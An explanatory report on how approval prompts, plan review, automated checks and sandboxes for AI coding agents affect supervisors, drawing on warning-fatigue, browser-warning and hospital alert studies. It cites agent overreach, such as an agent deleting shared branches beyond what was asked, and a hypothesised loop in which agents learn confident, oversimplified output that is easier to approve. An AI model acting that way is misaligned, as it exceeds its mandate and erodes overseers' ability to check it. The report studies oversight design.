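# Does safety engineering for AI agents help or hinder the people who supervise them?

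## What safety friction for AI agents is and how its effect on people is measured

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its operator is the person who directs or supervises it and answers its requests. Agents sometimes do damage in ordinary use by deleting the wrong thing, misreading an instruction or doing more than anyone asked. To limit the damage, companies add steps before an agent's proposed action takes effect. Friction is the general name for any such step that takes time or effort, whether from a person or the software.

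Friction also affects the operator. A step that prompts a second look may catch the operator's own mistakes as well as the agent's, but if a step comes up a hundred times a day, the operator may stop looking. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

### A working session

A developer asks a coding agent on strict settings to fix a bug that makes an online shop miscalculate some discounts. The agent asks to read the files that contain the pricing code, and the developer agrees. It changes a rounding step and asks to run the tests. Two fail, so it asks to install a package for exact decimal arithmetic, which means downloading a stranger's code and running it on the developer's machine. Finally, it asks to push the result, which uploads it to the team's shared repository.

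Each request is an approval prompt, where the operator allows or refuses one action before it runs. The prompts look much the same even though the stakes differ a lot. Reading a file changes nothing, while a bad push can cause problems for the whole team. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and four possible answers. The operator can say yes or no to that command alone, or say yes and also settle later requests, either by stopping further questions about that kind of command or by handing later decisions to an automated check.

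Current products usually ask for approval less often than this. Claude Code runs a fixed set of read-only commands without a prompt, and according to Anthropic's documentation, new interactive sessions now start in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the operator. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard preset in which Codex, the company's coding agent, freely reads and edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, but asks when a command needs the network. With that preset, the developer above would see prompts for the package and the push, but not for the files or the tests.

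### The forms of friction and who pays for them

Requiring approval for each action puts nearly all the burden on the operator, who has to stop, read the request, judge it and then resume their earlier work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a request to "refactor the authentication module", which can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, command or call to an outside service.

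Plan approval replaces many small interruptions with one longer reading. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, which the operator can rewrite before accepting. The agent normally cannot edit the source code until the operator accepts the plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups plan review with other kinds of oversight that go beyond yes-or-no approval, such as editing a proposed action, flagging irreversible actions and redirecting an agent partway through a task. A closely related method is the checkpoint, a planned point within a longer task where the agent stops so that the operator can check its work.

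Requiring a second human reviewer shifts much of the effort to a colleague, and the person who wanted the work done has to wait. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer who asks the Copilot agent for a change may approve the resulting pull request (a proposal to merge code), but where the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count that one, so someone else has to review the change. Such requests often collect in an approval queue, a list of proposed actions or changes waiting for a person's decision. Since September 2026, a project can let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default.

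Standing permission rules require effort in advance, because the operator decides once whether a type of action is always allowed, never allowed, or needs approval each time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, points out that granting standing permission moves human judgment from the moment of the action to the moment of the grant. If the rule is too broad, the consequences come later. An "ask" rule still leaves every case for the operator to decide.

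An automated check is software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks an action without asking the operator. The check uses extra computation and adds some delay, but the operator still has to deal with false alarms, meaning blocks on actions that were fine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company tries to limit this burden. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the operator, and the product returns to manual prompts only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

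Sandboxes are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes them as boundaries that the operator sets upfront instead of answering a question about every command. The operating system then enforces the boundaries without anyone having to watch. However, people have to configure the sandbox, and they have to do so again whenever the work needs something outside it, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges.

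Dry runs and enforced delays are simpler devices. In a dry run, the software reports what an action would do without doing it, for example by listing the files that a clean-up command would delete. A person still has to read the list for it to help. With an enforced delay, the "approve" button might stay inactive for ten seconds, or a deletion might wait an hour before it takes effect. Waiting for the button takes attention and patience, but the hour's delay may not burden the operator at all if they have other work to do and the task can wait.

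### Four outcomes that people confuse

Whether any of this "works" can mean at least four things.

The usual measure of how well agent errors are caught is the catch rate, the share of harmful or unwanted actions that a human or automated reviewer stops. Many of these actions are overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the operator asked for without an attacker pushing it to. In a typical case that Anthropic describes, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" began deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies. A catch rate is meaningless without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every bad action by blocking everything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, therefore measures the overreach that participants block separately from the required work that still gets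 done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, not by whether a person is present.

A safeguard can be very good at containing the agent and still do little to catch the user's own errors, which get much less attention. The user may have named the wrong database, or asked the agent to delete a folder that a colleague still needs. A prompt that spells out the consequence gives them a chance to notice. An automated check may not. Anthropic's, for example, decides largely by whether the user authorized the action, so it may allow a mistaken request if the user clearly made it. Rules that block certain actions even on request can help, but they sometimes obstruct a person who knows exactly what they are doing.

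Safety friction also takes time and mental effort. Counting prompts is an easy but poor way to measure this. Yan notes that the number of prompts doesn't capture the total burden, and adds the time spent writing rules to the time spent answering questions. Even total time leaves out part of the burden, since ten minutes of tense reading takes more mental effort than ten minutes of idle clicking.

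Finally, operators may feel more or less in control, and more or less satisfied. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a reason not to treat these feelings as a measure of safety. The operator is both a user who wants the task done and an overseer who is supposed to be sceptical, and an interaction that pleases the user can weaken that scepticism. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly distinguishes actual control over permissions from the appearance of control, which an interface full of approval buttons readily gives.

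One safeguard can move these outcomes in different directions. When GitHub's Copilot agent proposes a change, the project's automated workflows, including its tests, do not run until a person presses a button, because workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that developers therefore find out later whether the agent's code passes its tests. So the button can stop code that misuses a secret, but it delays the discovery of broken code. Someone also has to click it and wait for the workflows to run, which may reassure a cautious team and frustrate a hurried one. GitHub responded by letting administrators turn off the approval requirement.

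### Why an approval rate is ambiguous

Companies can easily count approvals, so arguments about friction often cite approval rates. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without an examination that could have led to refusal. Because most requests may be harmless, a very high approval rate does not show that people are rubber-stamping, although that is the usual inference.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are harmful. A perfect operator refuses those 20 and allows the rest, for an approval rate of 98%. A second operator refuses 20 requests at random, perhaps out of irritation. Their approval rate is also 98%, yet on average they stop 2% of the harmful actions. A third approves everything and scores 100%. Flawless supervision and no supervision at all lie two percentage points apart. More generally, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate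 and *f* the share of harmless requests that the operator refuses, then

approval rate = *h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*).

Usage logs give the left-hand side of the equation, but solving for *c*, the quantity of interest, also requires knowing *h* and *f*. Anthropic runs into this problem in its announcement of auto mode. The company acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still takes its high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may well be true, but other evidence is needed to establish it.

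A change in the refusal rate is also hard to interpret. People might refuse less often as a session goes on because of habituation, the weakening of a response to something encountered repeatedly, or because the agent has moved on to routine steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. This matters for any product that uses past approvals to learn what to allow next.

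Operators also sometimes review an action carefully but lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) observes that prompts show commands instead of their effects on files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, so sometimes the screen cannot show the problem at all. Gaube and colleagues distinguish having the right information from noticing it and from interpreting it correctly. An operator who makes a mistake because information is missing is not rubber-stamping, and slowing that operator down will not help much.

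Medicine has the same difficulty with overrides, where a doctor goes ahead despite a computer warning. An override may be careless, or it may be the right response to a bad warning. Medical researchers have partly addressed this by judging whether overrides were justified. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, measures *override appropriateness* by dividing the number of clinically justifiable overrides by the total number of overrides. To decide which were justifiable, a researcher examined the records behind 300 overridden warnings, and an attending physician then reviewed each case. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, assess the warning and the doctor's response separately. Such reviews are slow and expensive, which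 is presumably why simple rates remain popular.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers all four outcomes. The research on friction comes in seven rough kinds, each with its own blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention research | How and why people stop responding to repeated signals | Whether agents' requests, which vary more, have the same effect |
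| Hospital studies | What alerts, forced stops and double checks do to trained people at work | How far this carries over: a drug alert concerns the doctor's own order, an approval prompt an agent's proposal |
| Experiments with people supervising agents | Catch rates, since the researcher knows which actions are harmful; causes, if chance decides who gets which safeguard | How people behave over months, with their own files at risk |
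| Tests of automated checks | Misses and false alarms on a fixed set of actions | Effects on the operator, and actions unlike those in the set |
| Usage records | What large numbers of people do in daily work | Why they did it, and usually whether the action was harmful |
| Surveys and interviews | Reasons, annoyance, the sense of control, and workarounds (ways of getting the work done that avoid the safeguard) | How many errors anybody caught |
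| Company reports | Internal incidents and product changes that outsiders cannot observe | What the company chose not to publish |

A single source can combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode, for example, includes an experiment on paid testers, attacks staged by outside firms, records of real sessions and counts from users' settings files. Anthropic, which sells the product, published all of this evidence.

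Experiments come closest to measuring a catch rate directly, but their conditions are less realistic. To get enough harmful actions to count, researchers have to plant them. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions are overreach, probably a far higher share than most operators see in a working week. Participants may stay more alert than they would at their own desks because they run into trouble so often, but they may also care less because the files belong to nobody.

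## Why people stop attending to repeated warnings

Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary work, so an operator may approve dozens of harmless ones before seeing one they should refuse. Psychologists have described four mechanisms that can lead people to miss it. These mechanisms often operate together, and the result is usually called alert fatigue, or approval fatigue when the warnings are approval prompts. But they have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

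### Four ways attention fails

Habituation comes from repetition, and research on security warnings still relies on a theory of it that Philip Groves and Richard Thompson published in 1970. As *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains, people form a mental model of something when they first meet it, then unconsciously compare each new sight with that model. If the two match, people respond less and rely on the model. Attention returns if something looks different, and recovers somewhat after a rest. This may be a problem for approval prompts, which look much the same whether the agent wants to list a folder's contents or delete it. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest that habituation to everyday notifications may even carry over to security warnings a person has never seen, since software guidelines call for a consistent look. However, they were proposing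 an experiment and had no results yet.

Vigilance can decline without repeated warnings, when somebody watches for a long time and almost nothing happens. In experiments whose main report appeared in 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report the occasional double step. Citing such studies, Bainbridge (1983) concluded in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An approval prompt avoids part of this problem because it interrupts and waits for an answer. The decline matters more for an operator who lets the agent run and watches its log, ready to step in.

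The "cry wolf" effect, the subject of a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, depends on what people learn about a warning's accuracy. Each false alarm lowers the warning's credibility, so people respond to the next one more slowly or not at all. Unlike habituation, this can be a sensible inference. If 995 of 1,000 prompts concern harmless actions, an operator who expects every action to be harmless will nearly always be right, but will be wrong about the other five. Changing the prompt's colour won't restore its credibility, but asking about fewer harmless actions might.

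People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 from laboratory searches that resembled baggage screening. It seems to occur because people give up each search sooner, since "nothing here" has nearly always been the right answer, and because they want stronger evidence before they report a target. If the effect extends to approval prompts, operators could catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve, simply because mistakes become less common. Reading a command is not much like searching a picture, so the size of the effect may well differ.

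### Bainbridge on the work that automation leaves over

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers of automated plants often regard the people who run them as unreliable and automate as much as possible. People are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, including noticing that the automatic system has failed and taking over from it.

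Automation also makes people worse at both. Manual skill and knowledge of the plant fade without use, and newcomers may never acquire that knowledge, because it develops through acting and seeing the consequences. People who only watch the process also don't have its current state in mind, as they would if they were controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual controllers might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

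When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear what the person should judge by. An operator who asks an agent for code in an unfamiliar programming language is in roughly this position.

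Bainbridge doubted several obvious remedies. Keeping a written log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Designers could artificially raise the rate of events to keep people alert, but if they made the computer fail more often to do this, people would stop trusting it. Computer assistance can also add work. In a 1980 study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, people performed worse with the computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer.

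Bainbridge's paper also suggests a drawback to asking people less often. People who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, so the most successful systems, which rarely require human intervention, may require the most investment in training. Bainbridge drew her conclusions from earlier studies and industrial experience and did not test them experimentally.

### Habituation in the scanner and on the phone

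Security warnings, like approval prompts, interrupt people who are trying to do something else. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) looked for habituation directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that. It fell less when the warnings changed their appearance each time, a design the researchers call polymorphic. *From Warning to Wallpaper* reports the same advantage among 25 people in a scanner and 80 at their own computers, using mouse movements as a proxy for attention in the second group.

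A single session cannot show whether attention recovers overnight, so Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images, including 20 warnings shown four times unchanged and 20 others shown in four different versions, and rated how severe each warning was. New images of ordinary software, added each day, helped to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. The average number of points where participants' eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

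People who look less closely at a picture in a scanner won't necessarily ignore a warning that matters. For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download, try and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks on their own phones. They told the students that the store had nothing to do with the research team. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Students had to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they passed a quiz on these before starting. One group always saw the same warning design, though the permissions listed varied, while the other group saw a design that kept changing.

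Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the group whose warnings kept the same design rejected 55%, and the group whose warnings changed design rejected 76%. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so rejection rates fell even without a large number of warnings.

Habituation may not explain the whole drop. The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have concluded that it was exaggerated. They also needed three apps to finish the day's task. But both groups had these reasons to ignore warnings, so the changing design is the best explanation for the 21-point gap between them. The experiment is especially relevant to approval prompts because the important information was inside the warning and varied each time. Many students apparently responded to the warning's familiar appearance instead.

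### Warnings that people do heed

Large-scale field data contradict the view, often expressed by security experts, that warnings are useless. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how Firefox and Google Chrome users responded to more than 25 million real warnings in May and June 2013. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the website.

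| Warning | How often it was false | Click-through, Firefox | Click-through, Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | Almost never | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | Almost never | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | Often, though nobody could count how often | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people ignored warnings much more often, but most tested older designs, and in one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

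The high click-through rates for SSL warnings fit the cry-wolf effect. A failed identity check can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but it often means only that the website's owner has misconfigured the server. The comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described. Some users were also presumably right to click through.

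The same data show signs of habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. For expired certificates, which made up 17.6%, the rate was 57.4%. Users also clicked through about half of the unrecognised-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt call this consistent with warning fatigue, though a correlation can't establish that fatigue was the cause.

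Making warnings harder to dismiss did little to stop people. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome users went ahead more often. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide once and that further clicks rarely change their minds. Offering more information didn't help much either, because hardly anyone looked at it. Users pressed "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's SSL warnings.

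In tests of Chrome's SSL warnings, design mattered much more than wording. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* describes a test of six alternative warnings, shown 130,754 times in total. An imitation of Firefox's warning raised the share of Chrome users who stayed away from the site to 44%. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then tried to write a warning that people would understand. They cut the jargon, shortened the text, made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". In a field experiment with between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings per version, users heeded the old warning 30.9% of the time, the new text in the old design 32.1% of the time, and the new text in the new design 58.3% of the time.

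When Google released the redesigned warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone does not explain the gain. But people's understanding of the risk hardly improved. In a survey with two possible answers, 49% of respondents correctly identified what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, which is about what guessing would achieve.

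Making the safe option more prominent may work less well for approval prompts than for browser warnings. A browser can promote "go back" every time because users usually lose little by leaving a suspicious website. If an agent's prompt promoted "no" every time, the work would stop, so the software would first need some way to tell which requests are dangerous. Approval prompts can also appear much more often. Most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, Felt and colleagues estimate, while an operator can see that many approval prompts in a minute.

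### The compliance budget

Some people notice a safeguard and deliberately bypass it. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Their decisions depended on the burden of complying, actual or expected, and on the benefits they saw for themselves and the company. The researchers suggest that an organisation should treat employees' willingness to bear this burden as a budget. Each demand uses up some of it, and past a certain point employees comply less.

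*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the perceived burden of a safeguard matters more than the measurable burden, and that the burden accumulates over tasks. It includes delay and the effort of restarting whatever the safeguard interrupted. On this account, an operator's fortieth prompt of the day can feel far more burdensome than the first, even if it takes just as long to read, and a tedious password change that morning may already have used up some of the budget.

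Giving an agent blanket permission immediately frees the operator from reading its prompts. This may seem quite reasonable to the operator, since reading each prompt takes their time but mostly benefits the employer, or nobody if the action was harmless. *Comply or die is dead* also lists a perceived conflict between security and productive work among the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking company rules.

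A remedy for one cause of inattention can worsen another. A prompt that changes its appearance may resist habituation because people have to look at it properly, but that takes effort and uses up some of their effort budget. Interviews are good at revealing motives such as saving effort, but they do not measure how large the budget is or how much of it a prompt uses, and neither quantity has an obvious unit.

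### Would it help to ask less often?

If attention is limited, a reviewer who sees fewer requests might stop more harmful ones. In an invented example of how this could happen, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. A reviewer who reads all of them grows bored and catches 20% of the harmful ones. If an automatic filter is used instead, it allows 980 requests and forwards 20, including 4 of the 5 harmful ones, to a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful requests they see.

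| | Reviewer reads everything | Reviewer reads what the filter forwards |
|---|---|---|
| Requests read | 1,000 | 20 |
| Harmful requests among them | 5 | 4 |
| Reviewer's catch rate | 20% | 80% |
| Harmful requests stopped, on average | 1 | 3.2 |
| Harmful requests that take effect | 4 | 1.8 |

To do as well as the filtered arrangement, the first reviewer would have to stop 3.2 of the 5 harmful requests, or 64%. In general, if the filter forwards a share *r* of the harmful requests and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, a reviewer who sees every request must catch a share *r* × *c* of the harmful ones to do equally well, here 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

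The filter helps only if the reviewer reads the shorter list more attentively. If the catch rate stayed at 20%, the reviewer would stop an average of 0.8 harmful requests instead of 1, so the rate has to exceed 25% for this filter to help. If a filter forwarded only one of the five harmful requests, even a reviewer who caught everything on the list would stop just one, the same number the bored reviewer stops without a filter.

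There is reason to expect an improvement, because the list is 98% shorter and harmful requests make up 20% of it instead of 0.5%, which should weaken habituation, the cry-wolf effect and the prevalence effect. Experiments would have to show how large the improvement is. The filter may also forward mostly obvious cases, and then some of the 80% would reflect easy material rather than better attention.

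### A model of attention as a limited supply

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same idea. It uses 125 actions of the kind coding agents propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan labelled each action by hand as safe, needing approval, or needing to be blocked. A guard built from fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer.

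The reviewer is a formula. Reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. By the 45th review reliability is 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard doesn't send it to the reviewer, or if the reviewer is already worn out when it arrives. Lowering the guard's threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions took effect, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, at which 22% of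 dangerous actions took effect, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

No people took part in the simulation. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that a human study would have to establish the real one. Falling catch rates among testers of a coding agent and alert fatigue among clinicians both support a decline, but neither establishes the assumed slope of 0.02 or floor of 0.2. The curve also simplifies the psychology. The simulated reviewer tires at the same rate whether the requests are varied or identical, and never recovers, whereas the people in the scanner partly recovered overnight.

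The best escalation rates don't show what settings a real product should use, either. The paper classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous because the author deliberately chose hard cases and counted every action that needed approval. When two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, sending most of them to a person makes sense. Ordinary work should contain a much smaller share of dangerous actions.

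The paper's measurements concern software, not people. The guard caught every dangerous action only when it also flagged nearly every safe one. The three reviewers were also language models, given cautious, pragmatic and strict personalities. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, while the cautious one considered 45 safe. If people disagree as much, the share of dangerous actions caught will depend partly on whose idea of harm the researchers use.

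### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In Turan's model, a reviewer tires over a series of reviews. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that over months and years, overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that overseeing requires.

The argument starts from Bainbridge. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its operator can absorb them, so the operator takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Since the agent now does the underlying work, the operator also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging the results. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its system on them, a tired operator's quick approval rewards whatever prompted it, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan.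 Later versions of the agent would then be easier to approve and harder to check.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Decades of research document lapses of attention under automation. For the loss of skill, the paper relies on studies of prolonged AI use, developers' own accounts and early brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a rather different activity from supervising an agent. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. This is a position paper and reports no new data on any of these steps.

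Its proposed remedies include rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and planting known errors in the agent's output, with a break or retraining for operators who miss them. Planted errors would give a direct estimate of the catch rate, which approval logs cannot, and would make errors less rare. But Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures applies: an operator who can't tell a test from a real fault may trust the agent less than it deserves.

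One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the operator has to authorise while following a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up. The browser studies give this some support, since Chrome's users became safer when Google redesigned the warning rather than through years of exposure to the old one.

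A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper accepts that these would help but points out that explanations can be wrong, can bias the reader towards the agent's answer and require attention that is already scarce. People asked for help on 1.6% of Chrome warnings, which suggests that these concerns are justified. The paper adds that no interface can make up for too many hours of reviewing in a working day.

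The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences cannot be relied on to achieve it if the people expressing those preferences have stopped paying attention. This reply is weaker than the other two, partly because it depends on the unmeasured training loop. Harm can also fall while oversight gets worse. Suppose that agents make a tenth as many harmful requests as before, and that the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 20% because such requests are now so rare. If 20 of 100 harmful requests took effect before, 8 of 10 would take effect now, reducing the damage by more than half.

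## Hospital studies of alerts, forced stops and double checks

Hospitals have tested whether added friction reduces human error, sometimes in randomized trials with thousands of clinicians doing their normal work. Some kinds clearly did, while others had no measurable effect. A university's ethics board ended one trial early because the safeguard was delaying treatment.

### How hospitals count wrong-patient orders

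In most hospitals, doctors order drugs, scans and blood tests by computer. They open the patient's record, choose the item, fill in details such as the dose, and sign. The software may show an alert, for example if the patient is allergic to the drug, and it sends the order to the pharmacy, laboratory or ward. These systems have reduced some medication errors, but they also make it easy to place an otherwise correct order in the wrong patient's record.

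Staff rarely report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, counted them with software that searches ordering records for an order that a clinician withdraws within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. The researchers checked 223 of these events, and 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. The search found 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009, and one clinician in six had placed at least one.

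Researchers phoned clinicians soon after the events, so they could also ask what had gone wrong. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that interruptions explained 80.6% of these mistakes. Clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, which people had assumed caused most of them, explained only 10.6%.

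The count includes only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. Spector and colleagues argue that these near misses are worth using because they have the same causes as harmful errors and occur up to 100 times more often, which gives a trial enough events to analyse. That is reasonable, but a safeguard could also change how often people notice their mistakes. If a confirmation step made doctors feel they had already checked their orders, they might review them less, and the count would fall while more errors reached patients. This is hard to rule out because Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found very little research on how clinicians catch their own mistakes.

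### Confirming and retyping the patient's identity

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomized trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. A third group had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen.

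Two later studies in emergency departments tested similar steps without randomization. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes an eight-week project in which clinicians re-entered the patient's initials and year of birth. Green and colleagues made clinicians in five New York departments wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity.

| Safeguard | Fall in wrong-patient events | Time added per session | Design |
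|---|---|---|---|
| One click to confirm identity | 16% (odds) | One click | Randomized trial |
| Retyping initials, gender and age | 40% (odds) | 6.6 seconds | Randomized trial |
| Retyping initials and birth year | 35% | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for practised users | Before and after |
| Confirming after a forced delay | 30% | At least 2.5 seconds | Before and after, with a parallel control |

Retyping led to a larger reduction than clicking, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The plausible range is a 2% to 28% reduction for clicking and a 29% to 50% reduction for retyping. The obvious explanation is that a person can click without reading, but has to think of a particular patient to type that patient's initials.

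Some of the benefit seems to come from stopping people at the right moment, whatever they then have to do. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), staff said they often realised they had the wrong patient before typing anything. In Green's study, clinicians backed out of roughly 1 in 200 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient.

Retyping can also fail to catch a doctor who is in the wrong record. In the emergency department project, the window covered about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details readable behind it, so the doctor could copy the wrong patient's initials and birth year from the screen. The step helps only if the doctor supplies the details from memory, or at least from somewhere other than the open record.

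These steps are short, but clinicians meet them constantly. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports that Green's delay reduced wrong-patient orders from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 and added an average of 2.1 minutes to a shift. Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time. The study counted only errors that clinicians would have corrected within minutes anyway. Nearly all the delay's value would come from also preventing errors that nobody would have corrected, which the study could not measure.

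Green and colleagues found that the rate of wrong-patient orders was 30% below its original level at first and still about 25% below it after two years. Some of the benefit may have faded as clinicians got used to the window, but most of it evidently lasted.

Safety checks can also malfunction. During testing of the emergency department project, the software sometimes let orders through without asking for the identifying details. It also blocked some clinicians who had misidentified a patient from placing orders for that patient for the rest of the visit. When the hospital first switched on the check, it appeared in every department by mistake, and staff had to remove it altogether before they could fix it.

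### A restriction that did not help

In 2016, US federal guidance recommended that doctors have only one patient's record open at a time, mainly on the basis of expert opinion. The limit seems sensible if interruptions cause most wrong-patient orders, because a doctor who stops to answer a question about one patient may otherwise return to the wrong record and carry on ordering.

Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested whether limiting clinicians to one open record at a time reduces wrong-patient events. Of the 3,356 clinicians, who placed 12.1 million orders, half had this limit and half could open up to four records. Wrong-patient events occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions in the restricted group and 88.0 in the other, a difference easily explained by chance. The result was the same in emergency departments,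 on wards and in outpatient clinics.

The trial is less conclusive than its size suggests, because clinicians who were allowed to open four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions, so for most orders both groups worked the same way. Their ways of working differed more in emergency departments, where the figure was 34.5%, but the restriction made no difference there either.

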